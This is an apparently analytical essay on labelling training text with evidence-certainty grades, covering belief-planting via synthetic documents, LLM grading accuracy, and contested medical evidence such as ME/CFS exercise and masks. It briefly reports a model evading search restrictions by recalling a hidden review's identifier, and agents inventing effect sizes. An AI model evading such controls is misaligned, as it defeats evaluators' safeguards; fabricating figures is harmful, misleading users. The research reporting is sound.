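A model trained only on tagged text may perform worse when the tags are missing. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained entirely on text with web addresses scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions when it received no address, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without addresses. Their method therefore ends with training on untagged text.

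Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the problem in an artificial language. Five choices between two sets of rules gave 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sequences had a tag that revealed some or all of the choices behind them. The researchers gave each model the start of an untagged sequence and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically.

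Given only five symbols, a model trained without tags succeeded 81% of the time. A model trained with tags that revealed three of the choices succeeded 7% of the time, and one trained with tags that revealed all five never succeeded. Given 25 symbols, the three models succeeded 82%, 88% and 83% of the time, respectively. The tagged models had learned to use information about the grammar when they had it, but they needed much more text to infer it.

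Patients often ask short questions, such as "Do antibiotics stop bladder infections coming back?", which give a model few clues about whether to draw on research reviews or parenting forums. A model that had learned those two kinds of text behind detailed tags might be worse at choosing between them than a model trained without tags. The artificial language is far simpler than English, so the size of the effect won't carry over. But the harm occurred even though half the training data was untagged, so mixing in untagged text may not prevent it. Developers who train a model on text tagged with evidence grades should test it with short, informal, untagged questions.

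### How firmly models hold rewritten claims

Rewriting avoids some of these difficulties because the model doesn't have to learn that a tag should change how it reads a sentence. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues are the best evidence of how well this could work.

Models usually came to believe a planted claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. For plausible claims, the team could use fewer documents and repeat them without much loss. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on many types of document, but it was much less likely to apply the claim in related tasks. A developer who tested only direct questions would therefore miss the benefit of varied documents.

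It also helped if the documents stated the claim clearly and never contradicted it. How realistic they were mattered much less. Rewriting graded text with a language model could therefore weaken the effect, because paraphrasing errors like those Belem and colleagues measured would make the documents contradict each other about the grade.

Longer reasoning had almost no effect on the planted beliefs, and models reversed their position partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. A mistaken grade could therefore have a lasting effect, and a user couldn't count on a more capable model to detect the mistake.

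Most of these claims were flat statements, so the experiments don't show whether a model can learn that something is "probably" true. But a developer can express doubt as a flat statement about the evidence, such as "most of these trials reported their methods poorly". One planted claim was such a statement about evidence. It said that Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, had produced strong trial results and won unanimous approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The approval was actually controversial, and the drug later left the market.

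A model trained on the Relyvrio documents also brought up the drug's "remarkable" results when the researchers asked only how the agency usually evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. Training heavily on a narrow subject can make a model mention it too often. Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a short marker that the model didn't have to predict. The model then mentioned the planted claims less often, but its belief in them was nearly as strong.

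However, stating a document's claim in the text before it can weaken a model's belief in that claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model on synthetic documents, each preceded by a prompt stating the relevant fact. The model held these facts better than one that had only received a prompt, but gave them up more readily under pressure than models trained on synthetic documents alone. Those models were trained on 10,000 documents per fact, compared with 200 to 500 for the prompted version, so the amount of training may explain part of the gap. The prompted model may also have learned each fact less well because it could read the fact in the prompt. Until someone tests these explanations separately, a tag would be safer if it gave the grade without repeating the claim.

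## Could a whole training corpus be graded?

Human reviewers have graded only a small part of medicine, which limits the supply of grades a developer could train on. The Cochrane library is a good place to start counting because its reviews follow one method. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues, 2026) turned each current Cochrane review into a question, for a total of 9,214 by October 2026.

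One review can supply a grade for each of several outcomes, and Cochrane's standard summary table has room for seven. If every review filled one table, the library would hold about 64,000 grades. This is a rough figure, because some reviews have several tables and many older ones have none.

Many of those grades are low. Vladika and colleagues sorted 16,501 Cochrane abstracts, counting each update separately, and labelled 6,878 of them (42%) "not enough information". The share was 74% in an earlier, similarly built dataset of 2,786 reviews from 2018 to 2023 (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024, *MedREQAL*). Language models assigned the labels in both datasets and often confused "the treatment doesn't work" with "nobody knows", so some of the difference between the two shares may come from the labelling. If the current library falls between these two shares, it has a verdict on between 2,400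 and 5,400 questions. The other reviews are still useful, since a model should also learn where the evidence is weak, but they add few established facts.

### Grades and claims

The Dolma corpus, for example, contains about three trillion tokens. When Jung and colleagues split AI-written medical conclusions into single facts, they found one fact for every 11 to 26 tokens. Ordinary web text is less dense. If it contains one checkable claim per 100 tokens, Dolma has 30 billion claims. If 1% of those are medical, that is 300 million, and each of the 64,000 grades would have to cover about 4,700 of them.

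That is plausible for a popular question such as whether vitamin D prevents colds, because thousands of pages repeat the same few answers. But many medical claims are about anatomy, diagnosis or the causes of disease, which reviews of treatments don't grade, and many treatments have no review.

Jung and colleagues paid about one cent to extract each fact and at most a third of a cent to check it against a review. At those prices, extracting and checking 300 million medical claims would cost about $4 million, so cost is not the main obstacle. Doctors needed six minutes per fact, so 300 million would take them about 15,000 working years.

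These prices cover only comparing a claim with an existing review. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) puts the average systematic review at 67 weeks of work. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) estimates that judging a study's quality takes 30 to 60 minutes. Grading the rest of medicine within a few years would therefore require machines.

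### Can models reach the reviewers' conclusions?

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models on a simplified version of the job. They gave the models the studies behind each of 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews, as full text where possible and otherwise as abstracts. For each finding, the model had to say whether the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, was right 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 60.4%.

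The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty the Cochrane reviewers had recorded. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. Telling them to first summarise each study's design and grade its evidence didn't solve the problem. A grader with this weakness would make most of its mistakes on the claims that most need a warning.

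Accuracy also depended on whether the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed and 41% of the time when none did. However, Polzak and colleagues had used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which studies agreed. This exaggerates the difference, because the 41% figure comes from questions that the model had already answered wrongly from each study alone.

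Jung and colleagues set a harder task for newer systems. An AI agent had to find studies on the open web and write a paragraph-long conclusion, which a language model then compared, fact by fact, with a published review. During the search, software hid Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review used for comparison. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, reduced further if any contradict it. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the agent covered, and F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

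In the first round, on 268 recent reviews, OpenAI's o3-deep-research was the best agent, with an F1 of 0.337. It scored only 0.508 even when it could open the Cochrane review. A second round in September 2026 used 185 reviews and newer models. The table includes four of these models.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
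| claude-opus-5.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The top score has risen, though the two rounds used different reviews. A score of 0.41 is less bad than it sounds, partly because a true fact lowers precision if the review's summary doesn't mention it. In the first round, with the reviews hidden, only 4% to 8% of the agents' facts contradicted the review. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, but no independent team of experts took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

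But depending on the agent, between 45% and 81% of conclusions contained at least one of those contradictions. Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs of agents at work, and in 18 they found failures in combining the evidence. Some agents overstated evidence that the reviewers had called very uncertain, and others reported effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Better search tools wouldn't fix either problem, and both would make a grade unreliable.

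### Software that applies GRADE

GRADE consists of many smaller judgments, and software handles some far better than others. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) tested fixed decision rules on 374 comparisons between treatments. The rules matched the reviewers' consensus on all 292 comparisons that had only one study, and on 96% of the overall ratings for the rest. Most of the sample was fairly easy to grade, because a comparison with only one study can't have inconsistent results between studies. Still, once someone has supplied the right inputs, a computer can do most of the arithmetic of grading.

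The inputs are harder to automate because a rater has to read each trial report and judge its risk of bias. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgments matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned a treatment and 70% of the time for the effect of following it. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that the model agreed with human reviewers more often than some pairs of reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

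Models may also score too generously. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of the field, describes two studies in which models rated the quality of clinical guidelines higher than people did, by 12.5% on average in one and by 22 to 60 percentage points in the other. The models tended to give guideline panels credit for good practice that the document didn't mention. That would be a serious fault in a risk-of-bias rater, because badly reported trials are common.

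*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is building to help people rate evidence rather than replace them. Human oversight is one of its stated principles. The tool starts with decision rules that are drawn from official guidance and that GRADE experts have validated, and the group plans to add generative AI later. A first version exists, but the group still has to evaluate, revise and formally approve it.

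Guyatt's group is working on an AI instrument for Core GRADE. In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), Guyatt lists what the reviewer must still specify, including the exact question, the source of the baseline risk, the threshold, the smallest important difference for every outcome, the statistical model and the expected subgroup effects. He also wants the AI to justify every key decision so that a person can check it. He argues that moving from evidence to recommendations remains well beyond AI because it also involves values, costs and equity.

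A sentence on a web page specifies almost nothing on Guyatt's list. A developer could set defaults, such as always grading the claim that a treatment has some effect, but a trivial benefit would get the same label as a large one. No one could check the justifications for 300 million separate grades, but people could check 64,000 if the software graded each question once and matched claims to it. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about five years, or a team of 20 about three months.

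Even that workload could shrink if experts checked only the doubtful cases. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for writing guidelines in which two AI agents rate the evidence in parallel and an expert steps in when they disagree. But two similar models can make the same mistake, and no expert would then review it. A developer using this method should also send experts a random sample of the cases on which the agents agreed.

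Existing human grades should become easier to collect. *GRADE concept paper 9*, by Whaley, Alper and colleagues, describes plans to give every GRADE term a definition and a machine-readable code. Software could then find all the reviews with high-certainty conclusions, even as the vocabulary changes. For example, GRADE recently replaced "publication bias" with the broader term "dissemination bias".

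### Reading a grade from the claim alone

Grading claims without looking up any studies would take much less work. That could work if models had already encoded how strong the evidence for each claim is. Tayebi Arasteh tested whether they had, using a classifier that had to predict a claim's grade from a model's internal activity at the last token of the claim. He collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of those claims had one of four grades. He tested 22 open models with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters.

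The scores ranged only from 69.5 to 75.7, with a median of 71.8, on a scale where 50 is chance. The smallest model scored highest and models trained to reason scored lowest, the opposite of what one would expect if the signal reflected medical knowledge. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims scored 78.9, higher than any of the models, and adding the models' internal activity to the classifier made its predictions worse.

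The signal also failed to transfer. Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two of the three grading systems in his data and tested it on the third, where it scored 52.0. On new clinical topics its median score was 58.0, with a range from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. He attributes the very high scores to the claims on those topics coming from a single source, which meant the classifier only had to recognise the source.

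When he asked the models to state the grade, they were right 22.2% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. Eight worked examples didn't help. Six models gave no usable answers without examples, and the other models' stated grades had almost no correlation with the real ones. He also pushed a model's internal activity in the direction associated with stronger evidence, but this changed the model's expressed certainty no more than pushing in a random direction did.

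Some of these failures come from the labels. About 96% of the graded claims report the result of a single trial, and no panel had graded them. Instead, Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by a risk-of-bias score and called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. A sentence such as "the drug reduced pain at six weeks" contains no information about how well the trial was run, so an expert who saw only that sentence would probably fail too. In the "high" group, 396 of the 513 claims were practices that later trials had overturned, labelled with the grade they seemed to deserve before those trials. A model that knew about the later trials and answered "low" would have been marked wrong.

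The accuracy figures also need a higher baseline than 25%. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so a program that answered "low" every time would have been right 48.5% of the time. The classifier's median accuracy was slightly lower, at 47%. The score of 71.8 doesn't have this problem, because it measures how well the classifier separates the grades, regardless of how common each one is.

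We therefore learn more from the study about the danger of grading by vocabulary than about whether models can judge evidence when given the studies themselves. It also included no closed frontier models. A classifier trained on these labels and run over the web might give a press release written in the language of clinical trials the same grade as a trial. FineWeb-Edu's quality score is similarly sensitive to style. Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the signal more modestly, to flag possibly weak claims for a person to review. The classifier scored 69.2 on that task, and he notes that a plain text classifier would do about as well.

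### When a model grades its successor's data

Any affordable scheme would have a model do most of the grading and then train a later model on the graded text. But the grader would have learned medicine from the same kind of text it is grading. If it has learned a popular misconception, it may grade that misconception highly, and the later model will learn it more firmly.

The error could grow with each round of grading. Suppose that 60% of the documents on some question make a claim, 40% make the opposite claim, and the grader doubles the weight of whichever claim it rates more probable. The first claim's weighted share rises to 75%. If the next model grades the reweighted corpus the same way, the share rises to 86%, and then to 92% a round later, even though nobody has run a new trial. If each grader started from the original documents, the share would stay at 75%, so developers should keep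 an unweighted copy of the corpus and regrade from that.

Milder forms of circularity already affect the research on machine grading. GPT-4o-mini labelled the 16,501 Cochrane abstracts, and a physician and a biomedical engineer who checked 100 of them found 92% of the labels correct. In the study by Jung and colleagues, one OpenAI model extracted the facts and another judged them, and an OpenAI model ranked first. The judge agreed with two doctors on about 70% of the precision labels, the same rate at which the doctors agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a doctor, but doesn't rule out a slight bias toward text from related models.

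The best protection is to make the grader work from the trial reports instead of its memory, but this is hard to enforce. In tests by Jung and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the software that hid Cochrane reviews by recalling a review's identifier from its training and using it to fetch the article from another database. A developer could replace the names of treatments with codes before grading, so that a remembered verdict would be of little use. Comparing grades with and without the names would also show how much the grader relies on memory.

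Graders also need to be tested on reviews they can't have seen. Cochrane keeps publishing new reviews, so developers can use those that appear after a model's training data ends. They would have to keep the human grades for these reviews out of the successor's training text until its testing was finished. Otherwise the successor could pass by reproducing memorized grades, and developers would have no independent check on the next round of grading.

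### Beyond treatment effects

Medical reviewers mostly use GRADE to rate evidence about how much an outcome changes when people do one thing instead of another, but most of a training corpus is about something else.

In mathematics, a claim needs a proof to be settled, however many examples support it. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any given limit, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture holds at every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number. A grader that rewarded large amounts of consistent data would have rated it very highly. Mathematical claims would be better labelled "proved", "disproved" or "open", perhaps with a note on whether a computer has checked the proof.

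Physics is closer to medicine. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when random variation would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. In 2011, an experiment in Italy passed that threshold with neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but the main cause was a loose cable. GRADE's distinction between imprecision and bias fits this case well, since the measurement was precise but wrong. Its starting levels don't fit, because physicists don't need to assign particles to groups the way doctors assign patients.

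Historians can't run controlled trials on past events, so they ask who wrote a document, how soon afterwards, for what purpose and from what sources. Ten chronicles that copy one lost account count as one source. Similarly, hundreds of news outlets may print one agency's report. For both history and news, the most useful label in a training corpus would probably be the number of independent sources behind a claim, which would also counteract a model's tendency to learn whatever is repeated most often. News claims also need a date and time, because the first reported death toll after an earthquake is nearly always wrong.

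At least one review in AI research has adapted GRADE. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), which covers 2,289 studies on how AI systems divide up work, uses all five of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty. Descriptions of how the systems are built start at high certainty. Claims that one approach outperforms another start at low certainty because researchers choose their own baselines, and all of these claims ended at low or very low. The method transferred easily, but when nearly every claim in a field gets the same grade, a model can learn little from the grades about which claims to believe.

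The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own grading system with two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence. Likelihood expresses probability in words; "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The panel's 2021 report applies both scales to the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gives a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end.

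A model could learn a lot from labels like these. Two scales make it possible to distinguish strong evidence that something has a 50% chance from having no idea how likely it is. They would also suit forecasts and other claims about single events, which don't fit naturally into GRADE. However, the panel counts expert judgment as evidence, so its confidence ratings mix evidence with endorsement more than GRADE's do.

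Education uses trials, so its ratings look more like medicine's. The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up in 2002, reviews individual studies and reserves its top rating mainly for well-run randomised trials. The Every Student Succeeds Act, a 2015 US law, ranks the evidence for school programmes as strong, moderate or promising. One well-run experiment with a statistically significant benefit can qualify as "strong", whereas reviewers using GRADE would often mark down a single trial for imprecision. The law's scale also has no level for programmes that good trials have found ineffective.

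Britain's Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools, comes closer to GRADE. For each approach, its guide for teachers lists the cost and the average effect in months of extra progress, and rates the strength of the evidence with up to five padlocks. An approach can lose a padlock if few of its studies were randomised or if the people selling it ran many of the evaluations. Because the effect and the evidence are rated separately, a teacher can distinguish a small effect with excellent evidence from a large effect with poor evidence.

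The parts of GRADE that transfer most easily to other fields are wording a claim exactly, rating the evidence separately from the advice, and recording the reasons for doubt. Nearly every field that gathers data has its own versions of indirectness and selective publication, and historians face a similar problem when only one side's documents survive. GRADE's starting levels transfer only to fields where researchers can assign people, schools or plots of land to different conditions.

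The names of the levels transfer least well between fields. "Strong" evidence for a reading programme may rest on one trial, while "high certainty" for a drug usually rests on several. If a developer converted every field's ratings to a single four-level scale, a model would learn that these claims deserve equal trust. A label that named the scale and gave the reason, such as "strong under US education law, one randomised trial", would take more tokens but avoid that mistake.

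## What can be labelled as fact when expert bodies disagree?

Even within medicine, two competent groups can apply the same four-level scale to many of the same trials and grade the evidence for a claim differently. Before labelling such a claim, a developer needs to know whether the groups disagree about the facts, the exact question, or what people should do about undisputed facts.

### Exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome

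People with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME/CFS, have lasting exhaustion, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Many also get worse after exertion, a symptom called post-exertional malaise. In graded exercise therapy, a patient starts at a manageable level of activity and gradually does more. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, recommended the therapy for mild and moderate cases in 2007 and advised against it in 2021.

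Between those two dates, Cochrane reviewed the trials. Its *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome* summarises the 2019 version of the review, which covers eight randomised trials with 1,518 participants. When treatment ended, people who had exercised rated their fatigue 3.4 points lower (confidence interval 1.6 to 5.3), on a scale from 0 to 33, than people who had received usual care, relaxation or stretching.

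The table compares Cochrane's approach with the one in NICE's *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021).

| | Cochrane, 2019 | NICE, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 8 of any exercise therapy | 12 of graded exercise, plus a few of other kinds |
| Pooling | All exercise therapies together, against all "passive" comparisons | Mostly kept separate |
| Timing | End of treatment and long term | Each trial's longest follow-up |
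| Post-exertional malaise | Not required | Rated down unless nearly all participants had it |
| Certainty about fatigue | Moderate at end of treatment, very low later | Low or very low |

NICE set aside the 2017 version of Cochrane's review because it pooled different kinds of exercise and left out outcomes that NICE's committee considered critical, such as cognitive function and return to work. The trials' main weakness, which both groups recognised, was that patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue, so their hopes could have influenced the scores. Cochrane's reviewers lowered the certainty rating of the evidence by one level in total, while NICE lowered it by two or more for risk of bias, imprecision and indirectness.

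Indirectness is the most disputed of these. Most trials recruited patients under a 1994 American definition that treats post-exertional malaise as optional, and the committee argued that patients who have it may respond differently. White, Abbey and colleagues (2023) object in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* that NICE wrote a new definition of the illness and then used it to downgrade nearly 30 years of research. Some of these critics ran PACE, the largest trial.

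NICE had already re-examined this point after commenters on its draft complained. It counted evidence as direct if at least 95% of participants had post-exertional malaise, and only one trial comparing graded exercise with usual care met that threshold. The overall ratings did not change, so indirectness alone can't explain the low grades. But patients in the trial that met the threshold did report less fatigue at 12 weeks, which weakens the suggestion that exercise helps only people without post-exertional malaise.

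When the outcome is measured matters more. In PACE, the exercise group was doing better than the usual-care group after 12 months, but the groups were about equal two and a half years after the trial began. NICE concluded that any early benefit may not have lasted. White and colleagues reply that 44% of participants had received further therapy by then, which made the groups harder to compare. That is a good point, but it still leaves no good evidence of a lasting benefit. "Less fatigue at the end of treatment" and "less fatigue two years later" are separate claims, and Cochrane graded them separately.

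NICE found no harms in the trial data but noted that trials rarely reported them. In interviews and surveys, some patients described getting worse and feeling pressure to continue. *What Primary Care Practitioners Need to Know about the New NICE Guideline* defends the committee's use of these reports, which it describes as low in quality but consistent. White and colleagues say that NICE reversed the usual hierarchy of evidence. They cite a meta-analysis of ten trials in which exercise did not lead more people to withdraw from treatment or rate their health as worse, although 11% of people in the exercise groups dropped out of follow-up, compared with 7% in the other groups. Interviews can establish that some people deteriorated during the therapy, but not how often this happens or whether the therapy caused it.

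The two sides also disagree about what the treatment is. NICE rules out programmes with fixed increases in activity, but allows a flexible, personalised programme, overseen by a specialist physiotherapist, for patients who want one. White and colleagues say the trials already worked flexibly, but *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* argues from the therapists' instructions that the trials did not.

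Neither body has changed its position. In *NICE guideline on ME/CFS*, Barry, Kelley and colleagues defend the 2021 advice as robust. Cochrane promised in 2019 to update its review but abandoned the plan in December 2024, citing a shortage of new research and resources in its *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'*. Patients and others then signed a petition, which Retraction Watch covers in *Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy* (2025). Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in* reports that Cochrane also rejected its own advisory group's request to mark the review as out of date. The review now has a 2024 citation, although its last search for trials was in May 2014. A training tag based on the citation date would make the review look newer than NICE's guideline.

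More recent reviews fall between the two. *Comparative efficacy of various exercise therapies for chronic fatigue syndrome* rates the evidence that graded exercise reduces fatigue as moderate just after treatment and low at follow-up. A 2022 American review, quoted by White and colleagues, rates the evidence low and the benefit small to moderate. *The efficacy of exercise in patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome* (2026) pools 17 trials and finds a larger average benefit, but the results vary widely between trials. Pooling the results again is unlikely to end the disagreement while most trials are unblinded and rely on patients' own ratings.

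### Red and processed meat

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, asked 22 scientists to assess meat in 2015. They classified processed meat, such as bacon and ham, as carcinogenic to humans and red meat as probably carcinogenic. In 2019, NutriRECS, an independent group of researchers that includes Gordon Guyatt, suggested that adults keep eating both at their current levels. Newspapers presented the two positions as a direct contradiction.

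The groups had asked different questions. IARC asks whether something can cause cancer at all, and its categories describe the strength of the evidence. Processed meat is in the same category as tobacco because IARC is confident that both cause cancer, although tobacco kills far more people. NutriRECS asked how much difference eating less meat would make to someone who eats it.

IARC's scientists reported an analysis of ten cohort studies in which each 50 grams of processed meat eaten per day was associated with an 18% higher risk of bowel cancer. If 5 in every 100 people would otherwise get bowel cancer in their lifetime, eating that much every day for life would raise the number to about 6. NutriRECS estimated that eating three fewer servings of red meat a week might prevent about 7 cancer deaths per 1,000 people over a lifetime. Both estimates describe a small effect for one person.

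The groups also differ in how far they trust the studies. IARC gave weight to consistent results across populations and to laboratory research on how meat might damage the bowel. NutriRECS used GRADE, which initially rates cohort studies as low-certainty evidence, and a relative risk of 1.18 is far too small to raise that rating. So IARC rates the evidence linking processed meat to bowel cancer as "sufficient" and NutriRECS rates it no better than "low", although they disagree little about what the cohorts found.

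NutriRECS then had to decide whether the possible benefit of eating less meat justified the effort. The panel took the viewpoint of an individual who eats meat, looked at research on how attached such people are to it, and did not consider animal welfare or the environment. Eleven of the 14 members voted for a weak recommendation to continue eating the same amount, and three for a weak recommendation to eat less.

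The panel called the possible benefit of 7 per 1,000 very small, but it lies between the two thresholds, 5 and 10, in Guyatt's pneumonia example. The cases aren't equivalent, since a short course of steroids is much less of a burden than a permanent change of diet. But if the link is causal, 7 per 1,000 would be 700,000 deaths over the lifetimes of the 100 million adults a health ministry might be responsible for.

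A developer could label "processed meat can cause bowel cancer" with IARC's category and "eating less processed meat prevents many cancer deaths" with NutriRECS's low certainty. The labels would not conflict, because they apply to different claims. "People can go on eating meat as they do now" is advice, so no evidence grade applies to it.

### Medical transition for minors

Some young people have gender dysphoria, which is severe distress because their sex doesn't match their sense of their own gender. Doctors may prescribe drugs that block puberty and, later, testosterone or oestrogen. The reviews largely agree on the quality of the evidence for these treatments.

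Reviews for health authorities in England and Sweden found mostly low or very low certainty about the effects on mental health. Miroshnychenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at McMaster University, including Guyatt, concluded in *Gender-affirming hormone therapy for individuals with gender dysphoria below 26 years* (2025) that they could not exclude either benefit or harm. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gathered the existing systematic reviews for its own report, which rates the evidence of benefit as very low. *Appendix 4 to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025) describes the department's search of three databases for reviews from 2015 to February 2025.

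The policies differ much more than the grades. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline rated the evidence low and still recommended puberty blockers and hormones for adolescents who meet its criteria. It gave more weight to avoiding irreversible physical changes that the patient doesn't want than to avoiding possible harm from early treatment. England banned new prescriptions of puberty blockers for under-18s with gender dysphoria outside research, Sweden and Finland restricted treatment to exceptional cases or studies, and about half of US states prohibited it. The US Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in 2025.

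HHS's main report argues that doctors should refuse treatments whose risks are out of proportion to their benefits, even if patients ask for them. In this view, those who want to change a healthy body permanently must first show that the change helps. Supporters of treatment answer that puberty also changes the body permanently, so waiting has risks too. The evidence for the main alternative, psychological support alone, is graded no higher, because reviewers in England found little good research on it.

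On August 14, 2025, Guyatt and four of his co-authors on the McMaster reviews published a statement about how people were using their work. *A Fight Over Evidence-Based Medicine And Gender Affirming Care*, by the blogger gidmk, quotes their worry that readers had taken the ratings "as evidence supporting denial of care". *Activist-biased medicine?*, a critical article from Gender Clinic News, quotes their stronger claim that it is "unconscionable to forbid clinicians from delivering gender-affirming care". The statement appeals to patients' autonomy as well as to the evidence.

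People who favour restriction reacted angrily. Genspect, a group that campaigns against medical transition for young people, complains in *Unconscionable Cowardice* that the researchers gave in to activists and called unproven treatments for healthy adolescents "medically necessary". justdad7180, in *More on the McMaster Mess*, argues that Guyatt misrepresents the purpose of systematic reviews. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), which had funded the reviews, told Mother Jones that its work was not ideological and that it had demanded corrections to the statement. The Advocate reports that SEGM had called the treatment experimental and its scientific basis remarkably weak in a Supreme Court brief supporting neither side.

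The researchers are right that a low grade doesn't show a treatment to be useless and can't by itself justify a ban. Genspect is also right that the same grade can't support calling it "medically necessary". GRADE allows a strong recommendation against a treatment when its benefit is uncertain and its harm is well established. Much of the dispute is therefore about how certain and how serious the harms are, including infertility and weaker bones, and about whether patients, doctors or legislators should decide.

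Activists also attacked the reviews because SEGM had funded them. McMaster's researchers announced that they would take no more money from SEGM, according to Transgender Map's *McMaster University*. The activists' opponents said that the researchers had spoken under pressure. Both complaints are reasons to check the ratings against the studies, but they don't change what the studies found.

### Masks against respiratory infection

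In January 2023, Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues updated *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a Cochrane review of measures such as masks and hand-washing. In nine mask trials with 276,917 participants, mostly in the community, the risk ratio for an illness resembling flu or COVID-19 was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, it was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). Many websites and social media users took this to mean that masks are ineffective, according to Science Feedback's *Multiple studies show face masks reduce spread of COVID-19*.

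In March 2023, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate and misleading. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) explains that the trials tested efforts to get people to wear masks. In the most heavily weighted community trial, 42.3% of people encouraged to wear a mask did so, compared with 13.3% of the others. Soares-Weiser wrote that the results were inconclusive and could not show whether wearing a mask protects the wearer. She also apologised for the wording of the plain-language summary.

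The result of a mask trial depends heavily on how many people in each group wear masks. Suppose a mask cuts the wearer's risk by 20% and does nothing for anyone else. If 42.3% of one group and 13.3% of the other wear masks, a perfectly run trial would find a risk ratio of about 0.94, almost the same as the pooled 0.95. The pooled result is also compatible with masks doing nothing, and the adherence figures come from a single trial. Even so, "encouraging people to wear masks barely reduced illness" and "masks don't work" are different claims and need different labels.

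The websites' reading has some basis in the review's abstract, which states with moderate certainty that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". In GRADE's terms, that is a fairly confident finding of no important effect. But the same abstract later states that the effects of masks are uncertain, and the editor called the results inconclusive. Cochrane asked for clearer wording, then dropped the request in June 2024 after discussions with the authors. Software that collected grades from the abstract would record "moderate certainty, little or no difference" and miss the editor's correction.

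Part of the difficulty is deciding how small an effect must be to count as "little". In the review, Jefferson and colleagues estimate that 160 of every 1,000 people without masks would get a flu-like illness, and that with masks the number could be anywhere from 26 lower to 14 higher. They lowered the evidence rating one level because the trials weren't blinded, but didn't lower it for imprecision. That is consistent if a reduction of 26 per 1,000 is too small to matter. In a city of a million people, though, that reduction would mean 26,000 fewer illnesses, and a health department that considered this important would have to lower the rating further, to low.

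Other reviewers have reached different conclusions. *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* describes a review by Chou and colleagues that also included observational studies. The review found low-to-moderate evidence that masks help in the community.

### Misreadings that a label could copy

In the arguments over masks and transition, people treated weak or inconclusive evidence for a claim as evidence against it. But a claim and its opposite can both have very low certainty of evidence, as "hormones improve these patients' mental health" and "hormones do not improve it" can when the same poor studies are the only evidence for either. The error is easy to make because certainty is easily confused with probability, where a 20% chance that a claim is true means an 80% chance that its opposite is. A developer could guard against this error by storing a grade for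 each claim and for its opposite, and never calculating one from the other.

People also mistake recommendations for findings. "Do not offer graded exercise" easily becomes "trials found that exercise harms these patients", which NICE did not report. "Continue eating meat" becomes "meat is harmless". Software that breaks web pages into claims would make this mistake on a large scale if it removed phrases such as "the panel suggests". It should store advice as a dated claim about what the adviser recommended.

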